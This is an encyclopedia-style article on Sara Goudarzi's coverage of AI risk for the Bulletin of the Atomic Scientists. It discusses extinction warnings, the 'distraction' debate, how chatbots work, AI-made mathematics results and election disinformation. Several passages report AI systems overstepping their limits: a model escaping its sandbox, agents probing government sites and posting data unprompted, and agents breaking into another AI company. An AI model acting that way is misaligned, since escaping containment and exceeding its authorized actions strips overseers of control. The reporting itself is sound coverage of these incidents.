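# Sara Goudarzi's reporting on AI risk for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists

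## Sara Goudarzi's work as a writer and editor at the Bulletin

Sara Goudarzi is a science journalist and novelist who edits the coverage of disruptive technologies at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a nonprofit magazine and website about human-made threats to humanity. The Bulletin uses the heading "disruptive technologies" for risks from new technology, including artificial intelligence (AI), cyberattacks and online disinformation. The Bulletin is best known for its Doomsday Clock, which symbolizes how close humanity is to destroying itself by showing the time left to midnight. A panel of experts called the Science and Security Board sets the Clock each year.

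Goudarzi has written a fairly small body of work on AI, consisting of news articles, interviews, and introductions to other people's articles. The rest of an editor's work is published under other people's names. Readers can therefore easily credit Goudarzi with opinions that belong to a contributor, an interviewee or the Bulletin as an institution, which matters because they do not all agree about AI.

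### The Bulletin and its subjects

Scientists and engineers from the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program that built the first atomic bombs, started the Bulletin in Chicago in December 1945, four months after the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It began as a mimeographed newsletter, became a magazine, and is now published mainly online. According to the Bulletin's *Meet the Bulletin's new editor-in-chief, Sharon Weinberger*, the founders wanted fellow scientists to help shape policy and the public to understand what the bombings meant. They thought the bomb was "the first of many dangerous presents from the Pandora's Box of modern science."

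John Mecklin (2018), Weinberger's predecessor, found the same idea in Eugene Rabinowitch, a founding co-editor, who called the problems of the bomb "but one aspect of a broader and more complex challenge." The founders had left room for whatever came next, so the subjects the Bulletin has added since 1945 are not quite a departure from its original topic.

Climate change later took up most of the Bulletin's non-nuclear coverage. CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview with Mecklin in the Columbia Journalism Review, includes his 2020 estimate to the magazine that about 40 percent of the Bulletin's focus was nuclear and about 40 percent was climate. That leaves roughly a fifth for disruptive technologies, which Mecklin then regarded as a sort of "threat multiplier of the first two." On this view, a forged video or a hacked warning system, though not enough to end civilization by itself, can make a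 nuclear war more likely or a climate policy harder to pass.

The Bulletin has since given more prominence to its third subject, disruptive technologies. Its *2024 Annual Report* treats the subject as equal to the other two and describes all three as joined by "a driving belief that because humans created them, we can control them." The *2025 Annual Report* goes further and counts disruptive technologies, "including biosecurity and artificial intelligence," among the existential threats, meaning risks of human extinction or of an equally permanent collapse. This is a stronger claim than the one Mecklin made in 2020, but the Bulletin makes it as an institution, so it isn't evidence of Goudarzi's own view.

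Published figures for the Bulletin's readership vary. The MacArthur Foundation's *75 Years Later, Bulletin of Atomic Scientists Continues Expanding Reach* reported that the website averaged a quarter of a million readers a month around 2020, half of them younger than 35, up from 50,000 a month six years earlier. Coverage of COVID-19 drew a record one million visitors in March 2020. In promotional material, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) advertised more than a million monthly readers, but the annual report for 2025 gives "more than 500,000." The readership may have halved, but it seems more likely that the two figures were counted differently or that the promotional one came from an unusually good month. The annual report's number is the safer one to use. By either figure, the audience is much larger than the circle of specialists who write for the Bulletin. The website is free,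 while the magazine, which comes out every two months, is for subscribers.

### Goudarzi's career and titles

Goudarzi was a general science reporter before she covered AI risk. *Sara Goudarzi*, an undated author page at Live Science, for which she reported, lists a master's degree from New York University's journalism institute and a master of science from Rutgers University. It describes her as a Brooklyn writer and poet who covers anything "from cosmology to climate change," teaches writing at New York University and is working on her first novel. That novel, *The Almond in the Apricot*, has since been published. Her staff biography at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also titled *Sara Goudarzi*, lists it along with several children's titles, including *Leila's Day at the Pool*, and work for Scientific American, The New York Times and National Geographic News.

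None of that background is specific to AI, which probably helps explain why she relies on people with research careers in the field when she writes about it. In *How the bad science of AI doomerism is good for big business* (Goudarzi, 2026), which the left-wing news site People's World ran in October 2026, she makes much of the argument by quoting critics such as David Widder of the University of Texas at Austin and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute. But she also writes in her own voice that the "doomer narrative" has overshadowed AI's more immediate risks, so it helps to check whether each claim is hers or a quoted source's.

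Sources give Goudarzi two job titles. Her staff biography and the author note that accompanied the October 2026 article, People's World's *Sara Goudarzi* (2026), list her as "associate editor." The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), in its January 1 newsletter, called her "disruptive technologies editor," the title she also signs with. These very likely describe the same post, with "associate editor" as a rank that several people can hold and "disruptive technologies" as the subject she oversees. Jessica McKenzie, for example, was hired in 2021 as an associate editor "overseeing the organization's climate change coverage" (Ahmed, 2021, *McKenzie joins the Bulletin as associate editor*).

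Goudarzi's biography gives no date for when she started at the Bulletin. Her earliest known byline there is from December 29, 2022, on a selection of that year's articles about technology. The Bulletin is unlikely to have given that task to someone who had just arrived, so she had probably been there for some time, though it is unclear how long.

### What a section editor does

An editor in charge of a subject decides what articles it needs and finds people to write them. At the Bulletin, those people are often researchers or policy specialists rather than journalists. The editor's work on a draft can range from cutting a paragraph to asking for a different structure, but the argument remains the contributor's. Goudarzi also conducts interviews, in which only the questions are hers. She also makes a year-end selection and writes a short introduction to it.

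More than one desk at the Bulletin handles articles about AI, according to the underlying data of its web pages, which lists editors separately from authors. Steph Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argued for a layered system of defense before AI-enabled bioweapons become demonstrably effective. Matt Field, who handles biosecurity, edited that article. François Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin (2026), in *AI for peace*, covered a meeting in Rome at which Nobel laureates called for the disarming of both AI and nuclear weapons. Diaz-Maurin was also the article's editor, although the Bulletin files it under Disruptive Technologies as well as Nuclear Risk. The heading at the top of a page is therefore poor evidence that Goudarzi worked on the article.

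A more serious problem in the same data is each page's "Written by" label, which other websites can display when someone shares the link. The name in it is not always the writer's. The label gives Field for Guerra's article and Sarah Starkey for *Apply to be a 2026 Bulletin Editorial Fellow* (Mecklin, 2026), an announcement she edited and illustrated. The byline on the article itself is therefore a safer basis for quoting it as Goudarzi's than a link preview that says "Written by Sara Goudarzi".

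### The year-end selections of 2022 and 2023

Goudarzi's selections of pieces show her editing most clearly because she publishes them under her own name. Goudarzi (2022) picked four pieces to represent "some of the major events and concerns of 2022."

One was by Alan C. Miller, a Pulitzer Prize-winning journalist, on how conspiracy theories undermine democracy. It discussed the suspicion of fraud in the 2020 presidential election, which about two-thirds of Republicans and a third of all Americans shared. Another was a package of three articles, by experts from artistic and technical fields, on whether AI would destroy art or only change it. A third, which the Bulletin first ran before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in June, drew on a report by the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group, to describe the digital threats facing women who seek abortions.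 The remaining piece was about Russian and Chinese efforts to persuade audiences in the Global South that the United States was to blame for the war in Ukraine. It described the two countries' use of social media influencers, spam services and partnerships with media organizations, and discussed whether this propaganda changes minds or only brings out existing biases.

AI is the main subject of only one of the four choices. Goudarzi mentions AI surveillance in her introduction, in connection with abortion, but two of the choices are about false information and would have made sense even in a year without any advance in AI. She did not mention ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released a month earlier.

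None of the four is about something that could end civilization. Mecklin told an interviewer in 2022 that the Bulletin covers "the most important things first and most strongly." He meant existential threats, because other issues can't play out without a civilization. Conspiracy theories and propaganda fit that rule if they are considered threat multipliers, as Mecklin considered them. AI art is harder to fit. Goudarzi's choices seem to be more about technology doing harm, or threatening to, in ordinary life, such as in an election, in a studio, or on the phone of a woman looking for a clinic.

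A year later the subject had changed to AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) announced Goudarzi's selection for 2023 in its January 1 newsletter. According to a short text under her name, AI had taken up "a generous amount of real estate" in the Bulletin's digital pages, where authors and editors had tried to get through the noise, explain how the applications work, and examine "what the risks and possibilities of the tech really are." The announcement names no individual articles, so a count comparable to the one for 2022 is not possible. AI also appeared outside her section, as Field's list of the year's best biosecurity coverage, in the same newsletter, included the potential for AI to help bioterrorists.

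The change of lead topic from conspiracy theories to AI partly reflects her priorities, but the first explanation has to be the news. In 2023 chatbots reached the general public and several hundred researchers and executives signed a warning about extinction. A technology editor who kept leading with conspiracy theories would have been neglecting the job. The wording is more informative than the topic. "Noise" and "really are" suggest she thought that much of what people were saying about AI was unreliable and that the Bulletin's contribution was to explain the technology. That is a view about journalism, compatible with thinking AI very dangerous or thinking the danger exaggerated.

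The shift also lasted. Goudarzi's selection for 2025 was about the power of big technology companies, with AI at the center. When the Bulletin advertised for editorial fellows in August 2026, it offered two subjects, biosecurity and "disruptive technology/AI."

Goudarzi's own opinions can't be reliably inferred from the lists. She could choose only from what the Bulletin had run that year, which depended on what contributors wanted to write and what other editors had accepted. Her stated test in 2022 was whether a piece represented the year, not whether she agreed with it, and a package in which several experts discuss AI art has no single position for her to endorse. In June 2023, a CJR interviewer who had detected skepticism in one of Goudarzi's news articles asked Mecklin how it fit with the Bulletin's origins. Mecklin replied that staff and contributors "have always offered a variety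 of views—some conflicting." One example was a *Newsweek* article from the month before, which the Bulletin's chief executive had co-written, with the headline "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century."

### Bulletin pieces on AI by other people

Although Goudarzi runs the section, her colleagues wrote several of the Bulletin's best-known pieces on AI. Mecklin interviewed Paul Scharre, an expert on emerging military technology, about global power in the age of AI. Thomas Gaulkin reported on specialists in weapons of mass destruction who tried to get OpenAI's GPT-4 model to misbehave. Susan D'Agostino, a writer with a doctorate in mathematics, conducted several earlier interviews with AI researchers. The Bulletin hired her as an associate editor in February 2021 (*Susan D'Agostino joins the Bulletin*, 2021).

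The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' website has a topic page for articles that touch on large language models, the AI systems that learn to predict text and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. Only one of its seven entries, "Popping the chatbot hype balloon," has Goudarzi's byline. Two others are Mecklin's interview and Gaulkin's report, and four are by outside contributors, on subjects from military AI in Iran to Russian networks that flood the internet with propaganda to corrupt chatbots. Goudarzi may well have edited some of those four.

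A piece that carries a colleague's name may also be Goudarzi's work. She and Gaulkin share the byline on a piece about language models and the Doomsday Clock, which appears on the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *language models* page, a separate topic page with a nearly identical name.

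## The 2023 articles on extinction warnings and chatbots

In 2023, when AI became the main subject of her section, Goudarzi wrote two articles of her own about the fears surrounding it. The first, *Another warning from industry leaders on dangers posed by AI* (2023), appeared on May 30. It is a news item of seven short paragraphs, but it contains a good deal of argument. The second, *Popping the chatbot hype balloon* (2023), is a six-page article in the magazine's September issue and pays more attention to how chatbots work.

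### The statement, the letter and the range of fears

On May 30, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement. Its signatories wanted the world to give "the risk of extinction from AI" the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi reports that more than 350 people signed it and names three: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind; and Geoffrey Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto whose early research earned him the nickname "godfather of AI." The statement contains no argument or specific policy proposal, which probably made it easier to sign.

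Goudarzi compares the extinction warning with an open letter from March that made a more specific demand. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had asked AI labs for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but no major lab stopped. Marketplace's *Do we have an AI hype problem?* (2023) quotes the signatories' complaint about an "out of control race" and their fear that "non-human minds" might outsmart people.

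She then describes public worries ranging from effects she calls obvious, such as misinformation, bias, plagiarism, copyright disputes and influence on politics, to "more hypothetical, science fictionish possibilities," in which systems develop human-like capabilities and use them for malign ends.

The word "science fictionish" partly takes the place of an argument here, and the fear it describes is narrower than the one many signatories held. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe the existential risk story as one in which advancing systems "could elude human control," with unforeseen and possibly catastrophic results. A system could escape human control without resembling a human or wishing anyone ill.

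### Why worried developers keep building

Goudarzi observes that the people who create the technology often voice the more extreme fears, and she asks why they still release it and keep improving it. She doesn't answer, but she implies that they can't be as frightened as they sound.

The March letter's complaint about a race already contained another answer. A developer may believe that advanced AI is dangerous but expect rivals to build it anyway. If it stopped alone, it would reduce the danger only slightly, and would lose its lead and its influence over how the technology turns out. So every developer could keep going while sincerely preferring that all of them stop.

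This is a convenient belief for a company, since it excuses almost any product launch, and outsiders can't easily tell it from ordinary commercial ambition. Still, the companies' later conduct fits it reasonably well. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that Altman told OpenAI's staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs, and notes that agreement could be hard to reach. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also treats slowing down as a job for the labs collectively, with governments helping by changing the incentives.

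Fear of rivals is only part of the explanation. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" because of its benefits for science, medicine and national security. They present competition as good because it drives progress and keeps power from concentrating. Someone who expects very large benefits can accept a risk that frightens them. Goudarzi's article would have been stronger if it had asked whether they are entitled to accept that risk on everyone else's behalf.

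### The tsunami and the brakes

Goudarzi then makes the best argument in the article. She writes that AI isn't a natural disaster "like a tsunami, over which humans have little control," so if it is causing existential worry, "maybe it's time to put the brakes on."

She returned to the idea in an interview for Media Masters, a podcast presented by Paul Blanchard. According to the undated episode description, Goudarzi argues that people talk about AI as an impending storm, although humans control its deployment and can choose to work with it instead of letting it replace them.

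A reader commenting below the May article asked how anyone could slow AI research when it is going on in many nations.

In 2023, nobody had tried the kind of halt being debated, but by late 2026 there were some real cases. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI announced a pause in the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which lasted until October 1. Five days before the announcement, a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, describes a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

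*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that it was also the company's second halt in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had covered the earlier slowdown in August, which followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where a developer tests a system. Then, at the end of September, OpenAI held back a finished product, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" because it had become more persistent at completing tasks and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

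These pauses show that people can stop, but they were short, they came after something had gone wrong, and one company made them for itself. The September pause lasted less than two weeks, whereas the 2023 letter called for a six-month pause at every lab. ChatGPT and OpenAI's public programming interface kept running during the pause, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Condon quotes President Trump using Goudarzi's metaphor to rule out anything broader. Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there.

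On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order against further development of the most advanced models. They accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance and rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits cite remarks by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and SpaceX's Elon Musk about AI's potential to destroy civilization. They also complain that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable."

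Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs also cite documented cyberattacks by AI systems. Florida had already asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November.

As Goudarzi had framed it, either the executives mean their warnings and should stop, or they don't and the public should discount them. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit take the warnings at face value and use them as evidence against the executives.

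The events of 2026 also complicate the claim that humans control deployment, because people who decide whether to run a system may not control what it does once it is running. OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites, and in one case posted information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being told to. The information was public, so the harm was slight.

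### The loudest voices and the charge of distraction

Goudarzi also considers the possibility that the warnings may not be worth much. The loudest voices, she writes, may not be the ones describing the technology's present abilities "with the most clarity and transparency." She follows this with a tweet by Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington. Bender says that "AI bros" scream about a monster to distract everyone from what they are doing, which includes data theft, wasteful energy use, the spread of bias and the pollution of the information ecosystem. She says the public should pull off the monster's mask, as in Scooby-Doo, the cartoon in which monsters turn out to be crooks in costume.

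The tweet makes two claims, one about why people give the warnings and one about what the warnings do.

Bender's account of motive fits Altman much better than it fits Hinton. Hinton's departure from Google had become public at the start of that month, and he had no chatbot to sell. Many other signatories were academics without a company to promote, among them Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal. Academics have interests too, such as grants and attention, but these differ from the ones Bender describes. The worry was also neither new nor limited to the signatories. Hoes and Gilardi cite an older survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent probability that human-level AI could lead to outcomes such as human extinction.

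Bareis's *Ask Me Anything* (2026) offers the most developed scholarly support for Goudarzi's suspicion. It examines the websites of six chatbots, public statements by prominent technology figures, and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. It concludes that influential figures and an excited press together drove the hype, partly by presenting AI as either an apocalypse or a quasi-religious calling. On this account, a warning that AI could end the world can also advertise it, because the warning implies that the technology is very powerful.

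That plausibly describes how the talk spread, but it is less useful for deciding whether the warnings were true. Bareis defines hype as the promotion of something "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible," so anyone who calls the extinction warnings hype has already assumed that they are implausible. The list of 17 prominent figures also groups Hinton and Bengio with the heads of Microsoft, Meta and Google, though a claim about commercial motive needs to distinguish between them.

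The claim about effect is easier to test. It was also popular. The following month, the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today," which *Big bang, low bar* discusses at length. Goudarzi only quoted the claim in 2023, but she makes a version of it herself in the October 2026 article.

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three preregistered survey experiments on it in 2024, with a total of 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and the control group read none. To keep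 the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

Reading headlines about existential risk from AI mostly did not distract participants from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The headlines raised their ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12, though the second increase was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

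One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction. The third experiment, which had a larger sample and was run partly to check such results, did not find this effect.

The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats this as an example of a general pattern, in which people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about the others too. It also points out that Hoes dismissed existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when announcing the paper, so any bias she had would probably have favored a different result.

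The experiments measured what individuals thought shortly after reading five headlines. They can't show whether extinction talk takes up a legislature's time, a foundation's grants or a newspaper's front page, which are arguably what critics like Bender care about most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the finding as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects of extinction talk on funding, agenda-setting and regulation.

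However, there is some reason to doubt that talk of extinction is very effective at distracting people from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign groups, report that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize the public for long, while concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### How a chatbot produces text

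Goudarzi (2023) returns to the same division of fears in the September article. In the abstract, she contrasts "concrete and tangible" concerns, such as bias and discrimination at scale, the harvesting of personal data, and misinformation, with "more existential fears" that the development of chatbots will lead to machines with human-like cognitive abilities. She argues that people can judge these concerns better if they understand how chatbots work and what human labor and data go into them. She writes that the systems, "although innovative, are hardly the stuff of science fiction." In its newsletter, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) put the existential fear more strongly, describing machines that surpass human intelligence.

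A language model assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. After "The capital of France is," the token "Paris" might get 92 percent and "a" 3 percent, with the rest spread over thousands of others. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps to produce a whole essay.

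The probabilities come from training. Developers feed the model enormous amounts of text and have it predict each next token. The usual penalty for a prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Paris", the penalty is about 0.08 if the model gave it 92 percent and 4.6 if the model gave it 1 percent. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to make the penalty a little smaller. Nothing at this stage checks whether a sentence is true, so if the training text often gives the wrong date for a battle, the wrong date becomes the likely continuation.

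People wrote the text used to train the chatbot, often without knowing that anyone would use it this way. Paid workers then write example answers, rank the chatbot's replies and label offensive material, and developers use their judgments to adjust the system further.

Knowing this helps with some of the fears. It explains why a chatbot repeats the prejudices in its data and why personal details someone once posted online may resurface. It also helps a user who mistakes a chatbot's courtesy for a personality, since much of that courtesy comes from the workers' rankings.

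Describing these systems as "predicting text" is less helpful for judging how capable they might become. A model given the text "347 × 29 =" could continue it with any number that looks about right, and early models often did. But the only reliable way to predict the next tokens is to do the multiplication (the answer is 10,063). Predicting text well can therefore require abilities that the phrase doesn't suggest, and we can't tell from the training method which of them a given model has acquired.

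The division between concrete and existential fears has also become harder to maintain. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another AI company, which was alarming even to people who don't believe AI has a human-like mind. The incident was concrete, but it was also a small case of the loss of control that the signatories had warned about.

### Innovation

Goudarzi ended the May article by arguing that language models "might be fun to manipulate, but they aren't very good at innovating," because they predict text from patterns and not from "actual understanding or knowledge." This was a reasonable description of chatbots in May 2023, but it is now out of date. The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, where a result is either right or wrong and experts know whether it is new.

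djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians had resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. The Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859, fell on November 20, 2026, to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models.

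On October 6, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in a single day. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent solved special cases. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which a patient search through cases might produce. Most of the others proved or disproved general statements.

A defender of the 2023 claim might say, with some justification, that the models are still recombining what people wrote. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognized a favorite trick, which Sauer had used in a joint paper, in the solutions to two problems. But Sauer said the problems "could not be farther apart" and called the solutions "deeply creative." Human mathematicians also get most of their results by applying known methods where nobody had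 thought to use them. Another contributor, Tim Santens, said one result had seemed "complete science fiction," which awkwardly echoes Goudarzi's abstract.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, finds "clever new ideas" in the papers but knows of no direct practical use for any of them so far. The papers are therefore evidence of discovery, though not yet of useful inventions, and that is enough to refute the claim "aren't very good at innovating."

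The 2023 argument was weak where it inferred what chatbots could do from how they work. Today's models still produce text one token at a time, although developers now also train them on problems with checkable answers and reward correct ones. Philosophers can go on disputing whether any of this amounts to understanding, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis won't settle the question. But a reader who concluded from the mechanism that chatbots would never do original work would have been badly misled.

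Goudarzi was not alone in this. A reporter writing in Quanta Magazine, who had 25 years of experience and was professionally wary of hype, had expected AI to have a few niche uses in mathematics. After several months of reporting, the reporter concluded that fundamental change was coming.

### Errors, and what they mean for journalism

The same paragraph of the May article contains a claim that has lasted better. Because language models work from patterns, Goudarzi wrote, they "quite often produce content that contains errors," and an authoritative tone is no reason to believe them. (She added that the rule could profitably be applied to some human communication.)

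Her advice holds even in mathematics, where software can check a formal proof line by line. Software can't check a news report this way, and a false sentence about a politician looks much like a true one. Of OpenAI's 372 October results, 42 percent came with a complete formal proof, but within days three of the 372 had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics.

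On Media Masters, Goudarzi raised a similar worry about her own profession. According to the episode's summary of her view, chatbots scrape other people's work without distinguishing credible sources from unreliable ones, so they may spread misinformation and feed the public's distrust of the media.

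## Disinformation, cyberattacks and the power of technology companies

Goudarzi (2025) returned to the link between AI and false information in *Introduction*, a short text from December 2025 that opens the magazine's articles on disruptive technology. She begins by calling the printed magazine itself a disruptive technology. Inventions from the printing press to the internet often improved life, she writes, but each carried "the risk of undesirable effects far more consequential than their benefits." This is a strong claim to make about the printing press, though it is easier to defend as a statement about what might have happened than about what did.

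She then writes that "two distinct but connected forces," misinformation and AI, are shaping society. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video on request, connects them. Its output is now "unavoidable online," she writes, and includes new kinds of misinformation that are easier than ever to spread widely. She adds that companies are automating tasks with AI and people are using it to plan meals and write college essays.

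Those claims are Goudarzi's own, but the remarks about the uncertain future come from two contributors. Abi Olvera, an editorial fellow at the Bulletin, writes that nobody is certain how AI might ultimately influence the world and calls for more varied research into its risks and benefits. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge finds "nowhere near a consensus view" on the next decade of AI. Goudarzi reports that some people expect human-level AI soon, while others think present methods can't be scaled up that far and that the hype distracts from immediate harms. She doesn't say who is right. She also combines two opinions that don't have to go together, since someone could doubt that human-level AI is near without thinking that the hype distracts from immediate harms.

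In *What happens when seeing is no longer believing*, another article in the issue, Shapiro and McIntyre (2025) explain in more detail how the two forces are combining. People increasingly choose content they already agree with, and software increasingly produces realistic recordings, documents and photographs of events that never happened. A convincing fake is more dangerous to someone who never sees the correction. They propose an old remedy, reputation, supported by modern technology.

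### Whether more false material changes votes

Goudarzi's claim about scale is mostly about supply, and that part is hard to dispute. Generative AI has made false text, images and video much cheaper to produce. But someone who reads 200 posts a day will read about 200 whether there are a million to choose from or a hundred million, and the platforms' algorithms choose many of those posts. A larger supply changes beliefs only if the new falsehoods reach people and persuade them, and do so better than the older falsehoods they replace.

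Before the 2024 elections, many experts expected AI to worsen misinformation. Fortune (2023) quoted Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, as saying "I expect a tsunami of misinformation." He acknowledged that he couldn't prove this and hoped to be wrong. The same article reported that 57 percent of Republicans believed Joe Biden had not legitimately won the 2020 election. That belief took hold before most people had access to generative AI, which suggests that people can believe a false story without realistic fakes when prominent politicians promote it.

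*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, reviews the elections of 2023 and 2024, when nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote. Simon and Altay conclude that AI did not have the large effects people had predicted, and that politicians' own willingness to lie and break norms mattered much more.

Much of their case rests on research from before generative AI on how hard it is to persuade voters by any means. One analysis combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and estimated an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Nine further experiments by the same researchers, on personal contact with voters, also found an average effect of zero. In another study, researchers removed political ads from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds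 for six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. They found no effect on turnout, polarization, political knowledge or how favorably people saw the candidates. An eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters did affect turnout, but much less than commentators tend to assume.

American campaigns spent more than $15 billion in the 2024 cycle and would probably have found an easy way to persuade voters if one existed. Most voters have been loyal to a party for years, and they judge new information partly by its source. A forged video of a candidate mostly reaches people who have already made up their minds about them.

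This is good evidence against the predictions of 2023, but it has limits. Simon and Altay say they were skeptical before the elections took place, so they weren't neutral when they reviewed the evidence. Their review covers national elections in broadly democratic systems. Even if the average effect is near zero, an effect too small to measure could decide a very close race, such as Florida's in 2000, which came down to 537 votes. The Cairo Review's *The Future of Democracy in the Age of Deepfakes* calls the effect of deepfakes on the 2024 American result difficult to quantify, which is weaker than saying there was none. And none of these experiments involved a chatbot that can answer a voter's objections for half an hour. The results for personal contact give some reason to doubt that a chatbot would do much better, but they don't rule it out.

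The 2024 elections were also a poor test of paid AI advertising, because there was hardly any. Nieman Lab reported in November 2026, citing Poynter, that campaigns and other groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in that month's American midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. About 90 percent of the 2026 ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. The increase implies that roughly $60,000 was spent in 2024. Simon and Altay put spending on online ads on Google and Meta during that year's presidential election at $1.35 billion.

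The $187 million shows that campaigns now find AI useful, perhaps only because it is cheap. It doesn't show that the ads changed votes, or even that they were false. By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI. Fortune reported that month that more than 70 percent of them did not disclose the use of AI. Some used AI in place of stock footage, which doesn't mislead viewers about anything important. Others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas.

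Shapiro and McIntyre worry that a society that can't agree on basic facts can't hold politicians responsible for what they do, and that this damage could be serious even if no election result changed. The low rate of disclosure matters more here than the persuasion experiments, because a viewer who has seen several unlabeled fakes has a reason to doubt a genuine recording too. But Simon and Altay warn that alarm about AI and elections can itself reduce people's trust in democracy. Goudarzi writes in her introduction that AI misinformation is everywhere, and she should probably also have said how little of it seems to have changed anyone's vote.

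The Bulletin's wider coverage was more varied. Its *artificial intelligence* topic page lists "Don't panic: AI can strengthen democracy too," by Olvera, and Thomas Gaulkin's interview with Jibran Ilyas, a campaign volunteer who used AI to help swing Pakistan's elections. Goudarzi wrote neither, but they suggest that a reader of her section would also have seen the case for optimism.

### The interview with David Sanger

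In "Cyberstorm on the horizon" (2025), Goudarzi interviews David Sanger, who covers the White House and national security for The New York Times. The interview moves from false information to attacks on the networks that carry it. The two breaches it discusses are almost certainly Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, Chinese hacking operations whose names the title seems to play on.

The hacking group Volt Typhoon broke into critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Microsoft publicly identified the group in May 2023, and Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) reports that it has compromised thousands of devices since then. Some analysts think it had been active since mid-2021 or earlier. The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and the administrative tools already on a network rather than installing malicious software. They also sent their traffic through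 hijacked home and office routers. These methods made their activity look like ordinary maintenance. In March 2024, the United States and its closest intelligence partners issued a joint warning about the group.

The Salt Typhoon hackers compromised routers and switches run by AT&T, Verizon, Lumen and other telephone companies, according to Stanford CIS, and American officials linked related intrusions to the targeting of people in political roles in Washington, including 2024 presidential candidates. *Reconfiguring U.S. Cyber Strategy in the Wake of Salt Typhoon* (Simmons, 2025) counts 397.1 million subscribers at the affected companies. That figure, which exceeds the population of the United States, is the number of accounts the companies hold, not the number of people the hackers spied on. China denies involvement in either operation.

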